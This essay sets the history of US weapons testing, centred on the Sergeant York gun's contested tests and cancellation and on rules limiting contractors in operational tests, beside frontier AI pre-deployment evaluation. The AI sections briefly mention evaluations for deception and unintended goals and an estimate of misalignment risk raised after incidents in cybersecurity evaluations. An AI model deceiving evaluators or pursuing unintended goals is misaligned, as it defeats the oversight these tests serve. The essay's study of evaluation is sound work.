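# What failed defense acquisition programs teach about pre-deployment AI evaluation

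## How weapons and AI models are tested before use

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model's capabilities, behavior and safeguards before its developer releases it. It matters most for frontier models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The practice is only a few years old, and developers do much of the testing themselves.

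The US military has faced a related problem for far longer. It buys complicated machines from companies that want to sell them, and must judge from a limited number of trials whether those machines will work in a war. It has often judged wrongly. A separate office has overseen realistic tests of major weapons since Congress set it up in 1983. This is the Pentagon's test office, known formally as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Its reports go straight to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, according to its *Background* page. These reports and the audits of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, form a long public record of what tests found and what happened to the weapons afterwards.

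### From requirement to fielding

A US weapon begins with a requirement, in which a military service states something it needs to be able to do. For example, the Army might want a new field radio that carries speech for 30 kilometers and runs for a day on one battery. Officials compare ways of meeting the requirement, and companies build prototypes and preliminary designs to try out the riskiest technology before the government spends heavily. The next decision point, Milestone B, formally starts the program and commits the Department of Defense (DoD) to a large investment, according to the *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*. A contractor, the company that builds the weapon, then finishes the design and makes working examples.

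Most developmental testing falls in this phase. A developmental test checks, under controlled conditions, whether a system meets its technical specifications. Engineers put the radio on a bench, weaken the signal as much as 30 kilometers of open country would, and check whether speech still comes through. Contractors and the government both run these tests, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025).

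A weapon system must pass Milestone C before production begins. According to the National Academies' *Industrial Methods for the Effective Development and Testing of Defense Systems* (2012), it passes after completing its developmental tests and an operational assessment, which is an early, partial look at how it would perform in the field. The manufacturer must also have shown that it can build the system at an affordable cost. It then produces a small first batch, called low-rate initial production, to settle its manufacturing methods and provide units for the next round of testing.

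That hardware has to be production-representative, meaning it matches what users will get. *Operational Testing*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the Pentagon's buyers, quotes the criteria from a 2020 instruction. The hardware must have the same parts and software as the first production batch and, as far as possible, be made with the methods of full production. DoD (2024) has since replaced the part of the instruction that covers operational testing.

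The next step is the initial operational test. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether typical military users could fight with the equipment. So the Army gives the radios to an ordinary infantry company and sends it out for several days against soldiers who play an enemy and jam the signal. Suppose it rains, the crew has slept four hours, and nobody can work the menu with wet gloves. The company cannot reach its headquarters, even though the radio still meets its range specification.

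In a trial like this, testers judge whether the system accomplishes the mission (effectiveness) and whether its intended users can operate it and keep it working (suitability). A radio that carried every message but needed a factory technician each morning would be effective but unsuitable. The government also runs live-fire tests to check how well a combat-ready system survives attack, or how lethal a munition is.

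The last decision is whether to begin full-rate production, which means buying the weapon in quantity. Under the U.S. Code, the Pentagon cannot make this decision for a major program until the Secretary and Congress have received the test office's report on the operational test. The weapon then goes to units in the field. A commander declares "initial operational capability" once the first organization has the equipment, training and ability to carry out missions with it, according to DAU's *Production and Deployment (P&D) Phase* guide. Full capability can follow years later.

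The Air Force has traditionally kept developmental and operational testing of aircraft strictly separate. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), an aircraft that fails its developmental test goes back to the designers, and one that fails its operational test goes back to developmental testing. This process is slow, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average wait for a major program's first usable capability at more than 12 years.

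Programs often depart from the textbook order. Some start production before they finish development and testing, a practice called concurrency. Others combine developmental and operational trials to save time, or use a faster buying route called the middle tier of acquisition, which aims to finish within five years. The rules are also changing. In November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements, as part of a wider push to get weapons to units sooner.

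### Who does what in a weapons test

The program office is the military team that manages the purchase. It supervises the contractor, and its superiors judge it on delivering the weapon, so it has reasons to hope for good test results. A different organization inside each service runs the operational test, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command or the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force. These service test agencies belong to the service that wants the weapon, but they do not manage its purchase.

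The Pentagon's test office approves the plans for weapons trials, studies the data and writes its own assessment of the results, but it does not run the trials itself. By law, it is independent of the officials who buy weapons. The President appoints its director, subject to Senate confirmation, and the director's report goes to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The office had 173 programs on its oversight list in 2025. In May of that year, the Secretary told it to cut staff, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced its capacity to oversee those programs.

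### From training run to release

A frontier model starts with a training run, in which a large cluster of computers adjusts the model's internal numbers over weeks or months. The developer saves versions, called checkpoints, along the way. A later checkpoint may be more capable than an earlier one or behave differently. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to decline some of them. The developer may then add safeguards around the model, such as classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones.

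Testing can start before the developer's own staff use the model. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, describes an alignment evaluation that the model had to pass before internal use. An alignment evaluation checks for signs that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. This step has become more important as companies use unreleased models internally. Unlike a weapon stored in a warehouse, an unreleased model can be in use for months before the public hears of it.

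The developer also measures what the model could do if misused. It compares the results with a dangerous-capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, at which the company has said it will take extra precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two such levels, High and Critical. GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to its system card (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI still put Astra on sale, but the model's ability changed the terms of release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity functions first, with wider access for defenders to follow. A threshold therefore differs from a military requirement, such as the radio's 30 kilometers, because reaching it means that the developer has to take more precautions, not that the product has passed.

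Outside evaluators come in before release, at the developer's invitation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements:

- Independent groups run their own tests on early checkpoints. For GPT-5 these covered offensive hacking, planning of laboratory work, deception and long stretches of unsupervised work. Some testers received versions with fewer safeguards, so that they could see the underlying ability.
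- Reviewers check the company's methods without repeating its experiments. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company had retrained it to be as dangerous as possible, at a cost few outsiders could match, and reviewers' comments led it to change the procedure.
- Specialists try the model on problems from their own field and fill in a survey. Biologists did so for GPT-5, using a version that answers any request, and scored how much its guidance would help an expert compared with a novice.

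Government bodies test models too. OpenAI works with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, and as Astra approached release, it said it would have government agencies and some AI safety organizations test the model's capabilities. However, access to a developer's non-public information usually depends on individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. No one outside the company controls any milestone in this process the way the test office controls its report.

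The developer releases the model with a system card, a report on its tests and their results. System cards have grown long. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* puts the card for those two Anthropic models at more than 200 pages and treats such length as usual. In that card, Anthropic reports outside testing by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and raises its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Some of the reasoning in system cards relies on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on the finding that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed.

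A developer can release the same model with different safeguards for different users, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Testing also continues after release. OpenAI amended the Astra card twice in September 2026, once to add results from updated alignment evaluations and once to describe a new line of always-on agents that run on the model.

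### What the comparison can bear

Applying lessons from weapons testing to AI models requires allowing for some large differences. The Pentagon is a customer and can refuse to buy, whereas a frontier developer builds the model, runs most of the tests and decides whether to release it, and most of its customers arrive after that. AI models also come out much faster. Anthropic released Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 within months of each other, while a major weapon takes more than a decade. And because copying a model costs almost nothing, there is no slow first production run during which flaws can surface. The nearest equivalent is limited access for trusted partners, which a developer can skip.

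The division between developmental and operational tests may not carry over to AI unchanged. The National Academies' 2023 study concluded that Air Force test processes built on that division fail when testers apply them to AI. According to the study, a model in use is certain to meet conditions that its training data did not contain, so its owners must keep retraining and retesting it. The study focused mostly on military systems such as image recognition, but the point also holds for a chatbot that is updated every few weeks. The distinction between meeting a specification and doing a job for real users still applies to AI.

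Then there is the word "failed". GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) lists recent programs that it considers wasteful, and they went wrong in quite different ways:

| Program | What happened |
|---|---|
| Army augmented-reality headset (IVAS) | The Army bought nearly 10,000 units of two versions that did not meet soldiers' needs; they are going into storage |
| GPS ground control system (OCX) | The Space Force ended it in April 2026, after 13 years and more than $7 billion, doubting that it would deliver enough in time |
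| Sentinel nuclear missile | Estimated cost rose by nearly $35 billion to more than $129 billion; the Air Force is restructuring the program |
| Ticonderoga-class cruisers | The Navy spent $1.84 billion on modernizing four ships, then retired them before they deployed |

Only the headset is plainly a finished product, made by the thousand, that did not suit the soldiers it was meant for. The cruisers had served for decades, and the Navy gave up on four of them partway through the upgrade. The Sentinel missile may still work well. Its main problem is its price, so a lesson about testing from the headset doesn't obviously apply to it.

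Even when a test revealed a problem, the testing may not have been at fault for the delay. Program officials often blame delays on problems found in tests, but GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because it reveals that the plans were too optimistic from the start.

A collection of failures also cannot show what causes failure. Suppose that 18 of 20 canceled weapons had gone into production before their tests were over. If 18 of 20 successful weapons had done the same, the figure would give no reason to blame early production for the cancellations. GAO reports that 18 of 40 middle-tier programs entered that route between 2018 and 2025 with immature technology. One would need to know how the other 22 fared before using that figure to explain late deliveries. A single well-documented case, such as the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, can still show step by step how a test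 came to mislead the people relying on it, though not how often that happens.

Written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee cites the Amphibious Combat Vehicle as a successful program whose managers expected tests to find faults and set aside the resources to fix them. Early trials with users revealed problems, the program corrected them, and the vehicle then did well in its initial operational test. The testimony contrasts it with the KC-46A refueling tanker, whose delays have forced the Air Force to keep spending on the tankers it was supposed to replace. Comparing a successful program with a troubled one gives better evidence than a list of failures, although an armored vehicle and a tanker aircraft differ in many ways besides how their managers planned the tests.

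## The Sergeant York gun, from contract to cancellation

The Sergeant York was an anti-aircraft gun that the US Army began buying in the early 1980s. The Secretary of Defense canceled it in August 1985, with production well under way. The gun had met most of the specifications in its contract, but the Pentagon's test office, then about two years old, concluded that it did not adequately protect the troops around it. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) is the most thorough account of how this happened. GAO's auditors spent over a year on the program and watched some of the tests.

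The Army needed a better anti-aircraft gun than the Vulcan, which was out of date. The Christian Science Monitor's *Gun designed to protect ground troops* (1985) explained that Soviet helicopters could fly close to the ground and fire missiles at tanks, and that fast jets could attack at low altitude. The Sergeant York, also called DIVAD (for "division air defense"), put two 40-millimeter guns, a radar and an aiming computer on a tank chassis. A crew of three would drive it alongside the tanks and shoot at aircraft up to about four kilometers away. The Army planned to buy 614 for $4.04 billion.

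### The 1977 plan

The program started in February 1977, and the Army wanted the first unit ready for combat by October 1983, about six and a half years later. Seven other major Army weapons of the period took nearly 12 years on average. To meet this schedule, the Army planned to start production before development was over and to test less than usual beforehand.

The Army picked two of five companies, Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics, and gave each 29 months to develop a prototype. One short test, part developmental and part operational, would help decide the winner. The winner would then fix the faults the test revealed while it started building the guns.

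During the competition the Army took what it called a "hands-off" approach. Officials held a two-day design review at each company every quarter and otherwise relied on the companies' own reports. The project office was small, and the Army shielded it from other officials who might have wanted a say. The general who picked the two finalists had told the program manager to keep those officials out, according to Stars and Stripes (1985), a newspaper for the US military. Charles Bernard, who directed the Pentagon's land warfare programs and had favored a missile over a gun, told the paper that he asked the manager in 1978 how the program was going and got no useful answer.

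The companies also had a lot of freedom in the design. The Army set 12 firm requirements and ranked 43 more by priority that a company could trade away to save money. Ford, for example, left out night vision equipment.

The Army knew all this was risky, so it told both companies to use major parts that already worked in other weapons. The chassis came from the M48A5 tank, and Ford adapted its radar from the one in the F-16 fighter, according to Washington Monthly. Officials thought the main job left was to make the parts work together. This proved much harder than they expected, partly because nobody had designed those parts for an anti-aircraft gun.

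The other protections were financial. The contract that Ford won included three options, which gave the Army the right to buy more guns at prices Ford had offered while it still had a competitor. The options covered 50, 96 and 130 guns, a year apart, starting in May 1982. The Army later cut the third to 117. It had to exercise each option by a fixed date, whether or not the gun had been shown to work. If the Army waited for better test results, it risked losing the agreed price.

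Ford also gave an unusually broad warranty, which required it to correct design faults as well as bad workmanship at its own expense. But the warranty covered only the contract's specifications, measured under controlled conditions. If the gun met them all and then failed in a realistic battle, Ford would not have had to fix it.

The Army put off much of the testing until production had begun. The delayed tests covered how the gun would cope with cold weather, rough use and electromagnetic interference, whether ordinary soldiers could operate and maintain it, and how well it would survive in combat as part of a larger force. In May 1978 the project manager warned that so little information was coming out of the program that the Army might be unable to justify its requests for money.

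### The first orders

The manager was right to worry, because the secrecy meant to speed up the program contributed to its first big delay. The Army could offer so little evidence of progress that it lost the money for the first year's guns, which it had planned to buy in fiscal 1981. This set the production decision back by 18 months.

The prototypes were also less ready than the Army had expected. It had planned a 30-day demonstration of each one before the competitive test in 1980, but canceled the demonstrations because neither prototype was ready. The competitive test, called the "shoot-off", ran from June to November and finished two months late. GAO found that both prototypes had numerous shortcomings and needed a lot more development.

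The Army chose Ford. Gregg Easterbrook, a journalist who had been criticizing the gun since 1982, wrote in Washington Monthly that Ford's prototype had scored 9 hits and General Dynamics' 19 against drones flying in straight lines. Easterbrook relied heavily on unnamed officials. GAO gives no hit counts and does not question the Army's preference for Ford, but in January 1980 it had recommended developing both prototypes further before picking one, because the important tests of durability and maintenance would come only after the choice. The Defense Department replied that both guns would probably do about equally well in those tests, and that it needed the time and money elsewhere.

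Ford got its contract in May 1981. That November the Army began a "check test" to see whether the company had fixed the faults found in the shoot-off. It had not fixed them as required, according to Connor (1984), a GAO official who testified to the Senate about the program. The mechanism that fed ammunition to the guns performed particularly badly. Army and Pentagon officials still supported taking up the first option in May 1982, arguing that the gun met most of its performance requirements and had made enough progress.

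The Army postponed the next step, a seven-month test of reliability and durability, to give Ford more time to upgrade the prototype. After three attempts to show that the prototype was ready, the Army's test agencies decided that it was unfit for testing and gave up. Defense officials said that constant testing had nearly worn out some of its parts and that it lacked features of the production model. This is a reasonable excuse for one prototype, but newer prototypes and production guns also had reliability problems. The project manager and Ford ran a smaller test of their own in place of the seven-month test. When the Army told Congress about its reliability testing, it left out how far the testing had fallen short.

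In January 1983, GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* recommended that the Under Secretary of the Army see an assessment of the reliability tests before the second option came due. It also advised the Pentagon not to use the same buying strategy again until someone could evaluate how it had worked. The Defense Department answered GAO's repeated calls for caution by saying that the technical risks did not justify a delay and that staying on schedule would save money.

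The Army took up the second option, bringing its total order to 146 guns. GAO credited the fixed prices with holding down costs but concluded that officials gave them too much weight when deciding whether to go ahead. The first production gun arrived in March 1984, five months later than the contract required. The Army had ordered all 146 before anyone could test one from the production line.

### Five days at Fort Bliss

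The Pentagon began to intervene when the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering told the Army not to exercise the third option until it had solid test results. The tests so far had been short and unrealistic, and had used guns that differed from one another.

In March 1984, Ford and the Army began testing the first production gun. By Ford's own assessment, it met 18 of 26 contract specifications. Connor told the Senate that one of the specifications still open was the probability of hitting an aircraft that was not maneuvering.

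That summer the Army also held a five-day "limited test" with three production guns at Fort Bliss, Texas, on orders from Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger. The test was meant to be as close to an operational test as possible, but the Army did not yet have fully trained troops, settled tactics, or the normal support equipment and spare parts. Ford maintained and repaired the guns and helped process the data. Some people in the Army were reluctant to call it an operational test.

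The results were mixed. The Army's test agency reported that the crew did well for its limited training. The gun hit moving targets, and it could find, track and engage several aircraft at once, even with some electronic jamming. But jamming affected it more at longer distances, and reliability was still a problem. It also had trouble keeping up with M60 tanks, which were older than the tanks the Army was then introducing.

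GAO called the test inconclusive because the conditions were not realistic enough and there were too few events to produce meaningful numbers. Even a perfect score would not have shown whether soldiers could keep the gun running in a war, because the test lasted only five days and the manufacturer did the repairs.

### The reflectors and the latrine fan

The Fort Bliss test also led to accusations of cheating. In the same Washington Monthly article, Easterbrook wrote that the Army had fitted the target, a drone helicopter, with lenses that strengthened its radar echo. He wrote that the gun couldn't find the drone with one lens, but scored a hit after the Army had eventually fitted four.

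Army officers defended the reflectors by saying that a Soviet attack helicopter was bigger than the drone, so the drone needed a stronger echo to imitate one. That is a good reason to use a reflector, but the strength of the echo is disputed. An unnamed Pentagon radar expert told Easterbrook that it was many times stronger than necessary, but the exact results were secret and the article gives no measurements.

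Neither of GAO's accounts of the test mentions reflectors, and Connor's testimony contradicts part of Easterbrook's story. Easterbrook wrote that the test consisted only of shooting at this one drone, with no jamming and no other aircraft. Connor described engagements with several aircraft, some with jamming, as well as firing at ground targets. Perhaps Easterbrook meant only the live firing at aircraft. It seems safe to accept that the drone carried reflectors, since the Army offered an explanation for them, but it is much less certain that they made the test unfair.

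Denny Smith, a congressman and former fighter pilot, made a second accusation. After watching tapes of the tests, he said the Army had blown up target drones after the gun fired at them, to make the gun falsely appear successful. According to Stars and Stripes' *Problems with antiaircraft gun reported* (1985), the Army replied that the drones had strayed outside the safety zone. Both sides agreed that the Army had destroyed the drones, so the tapes could settle the dispute only if they also showed where the drones had been flying.

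The best-known story about the gun is that it once mistook a latrine fan for a target, but the evidence for this is limited. *Washington Monthly* gives the story one sentence and credits it to Michael Duffy, a reporter for the trade publication *Defense Week*. It adds that Ford officials called Duffy and asked him to say "building fan" or "exhaust fan" instead. If that call took place, Ford objected to the mention of a latrine, not of a fan. The story is also technically plausible because the radar picked out moving objects by the change in frequency of their echoes (the Doppler effect), and a fan's spinning blades could resemble a helicopter's rotor.

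However, Adam (1987), in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, listed the latrine fan among published stories that were not necessarily true, along with a report that the gun had swung toward a reviewing stand during an exercise in February 1982 and sent senior officers running for cover. GAO mentions neither. The details have also changed over time. Defense Media Network's *DIVAD Wasn't a 'Cure All,' After All* puts both incidents in a later round of tests and has congressmen, including Smith, in the audience. The Christian Science Monitor was already joking about the fan in 1985, in *Scrapping the York gun*, but no judgment of the gun should depend on the fan story.

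### The 1985 tests

In September 1984 Weinberger took the production money out of the next year's budget and put off the third option until the Army had finished another round of tests. Congress kept some money available on the condition that Weinberger first certify that the gun "meets or exceeds the performance specifications of its contract", according to Time. The new tests cost $54 million.

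The first, a developmental test of production guns, ran from December 1984 to May 1985 at three sites. The gun met or exceeded 141 of the 163 specifications that the Army tested, but Army evaluators considered 7 of the 22 misses particularly significant. The system that powered and moved the turret averaged 36 hours between failures, when the contract required 260. The whole gun averaged an estimated 21 hours, against a required 37. The radar had problems, as did the fuze that made shells explode near an aircraft. The gun also failed to identify certain incoming objects correctly, though the details are classified. No sound warned the driver that the turret was about to turn, which endangered anyone whose head was out of the hatch.

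The operational test ran from April to June 1985, when the gun was in its fourth year of production. GAO describes it as the first attempt to see how the gun performed in a realistic battle. At Fort Hunter Liggett in California, ground forces fought mock battles against aircraft, with lasers in place of shells. Elsewhere, the Army fired live ammunition at drones.

The Army judged the gun's effectiveness by comparing it with the Vulcan. The Sergeant York would pass if the force it defended lost 27 to 36 percent less to air attack than a force defended by Vulcans. The Army got 51 valid 30-minute trials, and some of its evaluators worried that this was too few.

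The suitability results were much clearer, and they were bad. The Army wanted the gun to be ready for use 90 percent of the time. In the test it was ready 64 percent of the time at best, excluding time spent waiting for parts and paperwork. The Army's test agency estimated that including those delays would have lowered the figure to 33 percent. Repairs took two hours on average, though they were supposed to take no more than half an hour in the gun's own unit and an hour at the next level of support.

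### Four readings of the same test

Three groups within the Army evaluated the operational test, and so did the Pentagon's test office. They all started from the same trials, but reached quite different conclusions about whether the gun could do its job:

| Evaluator | How it judged the gun | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Army experimentation center | Gave most weight to the 1,200 or more chances to engage an aircraft, instead of to whole trials | Ineffective |
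| Army test agency | Compared losses with the Vulcan's, leaving out trials in which the aircraft posed no threat | Effective by that standard, but not available enough and too slow to repair |
| Office of the Secretary of the Army | Used the results of the trials, without acknowledging the weaknesses of the standard | Significantly better than the Vulcan, with some faults to correct |
| Pentagon's test office | Asked whether the gun adequately protected friendly forces | Better than the Vulcan, but ineffective and unsuitable |

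The experimentation center analyzed the results first. Its evaluators distrusted the official standard because conditions varied so much from trial to trial, so they preferred to count engagements. Their 100-page analysis concluded that the Sergeant York was no better than the two older weapons it was meant to replace, according to a source who spoke to Stars and Stripes. The test agency then went back to counting whole trials. It also excluded some, which left even fewer than the number that had worried the center.

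The third evaluation, dated August 22, 1985, became the Army's official position. It was the most favorable of the three and came from the most senior office. Commenting on a draft of GAO's report, the Defense Department disputed the suggestion that the verdict had improved as it moved up the chain of command. It said that the center's paper was an early "quick look", written before a detailed analysis of all the trials was available, and that later evaluators had more and better data. It also denied that the Army had called the results favorable, since the Army admitted that the gun was ineffective against helicopters hovering beyond its range.

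The objection is partly convincing, since an early analysis can be wrong and the Army did admit the problem with distant helicopters. But better data does not explain why the final version dropped the test agency's doubts about the standard itself. Those doubts were about what the Army had chosen to measure, so more data would not have resolved them.

The Army and the test office judged the Sergeant York by different standards. Suppose a force of 20 tanks loses 15 with Vulcans on guard and 10 with Sergeant Yorks. The new gun has cut losses by a third, so it passes a comparison with the Vulcan, but half the tanks are gone. The Army could truthfully report a significant improvement. The test office looked at how many of the troops' vehicles survived and how few helicopters the gun brought down. Its director, Jack Krings, said the gun was "not operationally effective in adequately protecting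 friendly forces during simulated combat", Time reported.

The test had recorded far more data than anyone used that summer, and after the cancellation the Army dropped or rushed much of the remaining analysis. Babbitt, Seven and Muckler later examined 271 occasions on which a crew pulled the trigger and found that some of the partial automation had hurt performance (*Human Factors Performance Data for Future Forward Area Air Defense Systems (FAADS)*, 1989).

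### Weinberger's decision and the Army's defense

On August 22 Weinberger spent more than two hours with an Army general and the civilian officials responsible for testing and buying weapons. According to Stars and Stripes, the Army had drafted four options: cancel the gun, buy the next 117, or follow one of two plans to postpone it for more technical work. Five days later Weinberger canceled it. "The system didn't work well enough. That's the simple fact," he told reporters. He added that further improvements would not be worth the money. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Drops Gun After Seven Years and $1.8 Billion* reported that the decision went against the advice of "a lot of very trusted and able people".

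GAO counts 64 guns delivered out of a planned 614. Newspapers at the time usually reported 65 out of 618, and some later accounts say Ford built about 50.

On the day of the cancellation, Ford said that the gun had met the Army's contractual specifications, but it had missed 22 of the 163. The Army had the stronger argument that the Sergeant York had outperformed the Vulcan, which soldiers would now have to keep using, and that its radar could find aircraft at night and in bad weather.

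The Army also thought the test had been unfair. Pilots playing the Soviet side could hover up to six kilometers from their targets, and from there they destroyed the forces the gun was guarding. James Ambrose, the Under Secretary of the Army, told Stars and Stripes that the Army had tried to explain that a gun with a range of four kilometers could not hit anything at six. The Army considered the danger at that distance mostly theoretical, because Europe's hills and clouds would make it hard for Soviet pilots to hit anything from so far away. Other Pentagon officials overruled the Army and made six kilometers the standard.

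Ambrose was not a neutral witness. Before joining the Army's leadership in 1981, he had overseen the gun's development as a vice president of Ford Aerospace, according to Washington Monthly. But his argument deserves to be taken seriously, because Easterbrook, one of the gun's harshest critics, made nearly the same one in that article while calling for the gun to be canceled. Easterbrook wrote that Soviet missiles might have a very long range on paper, but a helicopter would have to come much closer just to find a tank.

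The longer range of Soviet helicopters does not fully excuse the gun's failure. Reports from the war in Afghanistan had described helicopters that could attack from six kilometers before the Army chose Ford, so the Army already had reason to worry about range when it ordered a four-kilometer gun. Officials who knew the test results also told Stars and Stripes that the software was never able to distinguish hovering helicopters from trees, rocks and hills, which would be a problem at any distance. The gun was also out of action more than a third of the time, for reasons unrelated to range.

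GAO concluded that the hurried plan did more harm than good overall, but that no one could separate its effects from those of the gun's own technical problems, which might have appeared under any plan. The Army had bought a simpler rocket launcher in much the same way with good results. The plan for the gun left few chances to find and fix problems before the big orders. When the program was cancelled, the Army did not expect to have the first unit ready before March 1987, ten years after the start. That was a little quicker than usual, but much longer than the six and a half years it had promised. The Defense Department agreed with nearly all of this. It said it had taken the risk deliberately and had learned a lesson, particularly about the hands-off approach.

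### The cost of stopping

In its last argument for the gun, the Army told Weinberger that it could have a total of 263 for another $200 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly*. That total combined the 146 already on order with the 117 in the third option. The newspaper interviewed a dozen people in government and industry and found that canceling would probably cost about the same. Suppliers had already made much of what the guns needed, including 200 radars that Westinghouse had delivered.

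This was a better argument than one the Army had used the year before. In 1984 its chief of staff had argued that stopping would waste the $1.5 billion already spent, and Easterbrook replied that the money was gone whatever happened next. The 1985 argument avoided this mistake by comparing only the future costs of finishing and stopping. If those were equal, finishing made more sense because the Army would get the guns.

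The final settlement, in February 1989, suggests that the Army's estimate was not far off. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Ford Sign Settlement on Sgt. York Program* (1989) reports that officials put the total cost to taxpayers at $1.445 billion, well below the $1.8 billion Weinberger had announced. The agency that handled the contracts had earlier said the Army had spent $1.2 billion by the cancellation. If the two figures cover the same things, canceling the program cost about $245 million.

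But the comparison leaves out what happens after delivery. The Army would have had to train crews for 263 guns and then supply and repair them for years, and the 1985 test suggested that the repairs would be constant. Commanders might also have sent tanks forward because they believed the guns would protect them. The Army had originally wanted more than 263 guns, and canceling saved a great deal compared with finishing the whole program, which would have cost about $3 billion more.

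Cancellation may have been better for Ford too. The company had been expecting to lose more than $200 million on the program, according to sources close to it, though another source called that figure greatly exaggerated. James Maloney, a retired general who had commanded the Army's Air Defense Center, thought Ford would have "taken a bath" on the third option, because it would have had to pay to fix the faults that broke the specifications. Dina Rasor, whose watchdog group had campaigned against the gun, wanted the government to declare Ford in default, which would have made the company liable for the whole $1.445 billion. Army officials felt that Ford had kept to the letter of its contract, and the government instead ended the program for its own convenience.

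Clearing up after the cancellation took three and a half years. Officials had to track an estimated 70 million parts across the United States, Canada and Europe. About 25 of the guns went to the Air Force and Navy for training. Most of the guns ended up in a government depot. An officer told the Los Angeles Times that staff there were keeping them in working order.

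## Who runs the test, and what the developer may do in it

US law now restricts the help that a contractor can give during an operational test, such as the repairs and data processing that Ford did at Fort Bliss. Private agreements govern most outside tests of AI models, and the developer sets many of the terms.

### Why Congress created a separate office

In the 1960s the Pentagon had no common policy for operational testing. According to the National Academies, the agencies that ran the tests often belonged to the organizations developing the weapons, and their staff changed frequently. Several layers of officials separated these agencies from the service chiefs, so decision-makers rarely heard test results directly. The commands responsible for testing also tended to set aside too little money and too few people.

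The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, a commission that studied how the Pentagon worked, reviewed this history in its 1970 report. The next year Congress passed a law requiring the Defense Department to start reporting operational test results to Congress. Those results still came from the services that wanted money for the weapons.

In 1983 Congress went further and passed a new law. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) traces the law to reports that the officials who bought weapons had conflicts of interest when they oversaw the tests, that testing had been inadequate, and that new weapons had performed poorly in the field. A program manager, for example, has a reason to test on a dry day if a test in the rain might expose a fault that would delay production until next year's budget.

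The Senate approved the new office by 91 votes to 5, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Accounts differ about which weapons persuaded the senators. The letter names the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* names the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, an armored troop carrier that was far along in development before it had a complete test program. The Sergeant York's early troubles may have played a part, but the law passed in September 1983, more than a year before the tests that ended that program.

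### What the director can and cannot do

The U.S. Code requires the President to choose the office's director from civilian life and without regard to political affiliation. The President can remove the director but has to tell both houses of Congress why. The director can speak to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. Congress deleted an earlier version of that right in 1993 and added the current one a year later.

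The director can see any Defense Department records he or she considers necessary and can send observers to any operational test and to the preparations for it. The most useful power is probably approving test plans. A service cannot begin the operational test of a major weapon until the director has agreed in writing that the plan and its budget are adequate. The director also decides how many units the service must buy for the test.

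Suppose the Army plans to test its new field radio with six sets, on flat ground, without jamming. The director can refuse to approve the plan. The Army cannot start the test without that approval, and it cannot move to full-rate production until it finishes the test, so it will probably agree to include a jammer.

In the report on the weapon, the director must also judge whether the testing was adequate. Congress must receive exactly the same report as the Secretary, who can attach comments but cannot change the text.

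The director cannot veto production, however. Once Congress has the report, the department can go ahead even if the report is damning. The director also has no authority over developmental tests and can only advise the people who run them.

### What a contractor may do

Congress wrote the main rules on contractors in 1989. They are now in section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which was section 2399 until 2022. Nobody who works for the company that makes a major weapon may be "involved in the conduct" of the weapon's operational test. A company that has helped develop, build or test the weapon also may not help set the criteria for collecting data, assessing performance or evaluating the results. The director may not hire such a company as an adviser on that weapon.

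The first rule has a large exception. If the Secretary plans for the company's employees to operate, maintain or support the weapon in combat, they may do the same in the test. This can make the test more realistic. When the Navy tested the Tomahawk cruise missile, the test office made sure only ship crews operated it, while contract staff maintained the equipment as they do in normal service. But a company that knows which launcher is under test can send its best mechanics with every spare part they might need, and launchers in the rest of the fleet may not get the same support.

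The director can also waive the ban on advisers after deciding in writing that they will be impartial. The Pentagon's inspector general reviews every waiver.

Contractors can influence a test through the equipment that reads out the results. In the test of a new radar for the AWACS surveillance plane, the contractor's own systems extracted the data. According to GAO, the test office insisted that military personnel learn to operate these systems so that the contractor had no part in processing the results. In another case, the contractor for a radar jammer reported that the jammer's built-in fault detector had become more reliable. The test office questioned how the contractor had collected and interpreted the data, and confirmed through its own oversight that reliability was still a concern.

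Section 4171 does little to stop a company or a program office from influencing when a test happens. The Army postponed one of the Sergeant York's tests to give Ford more time, and a late test can help a program as much as an easy one. After the Javelin anti-tank missile had its operational test in 1993, the Army made more than 50 design changes. It then planned to hold the next operational test in 1998, over a year after full-rate production was due to begin. Army officials thought passing technical tests was enough assurance, but the test office insisted on an operational test before the production decision.

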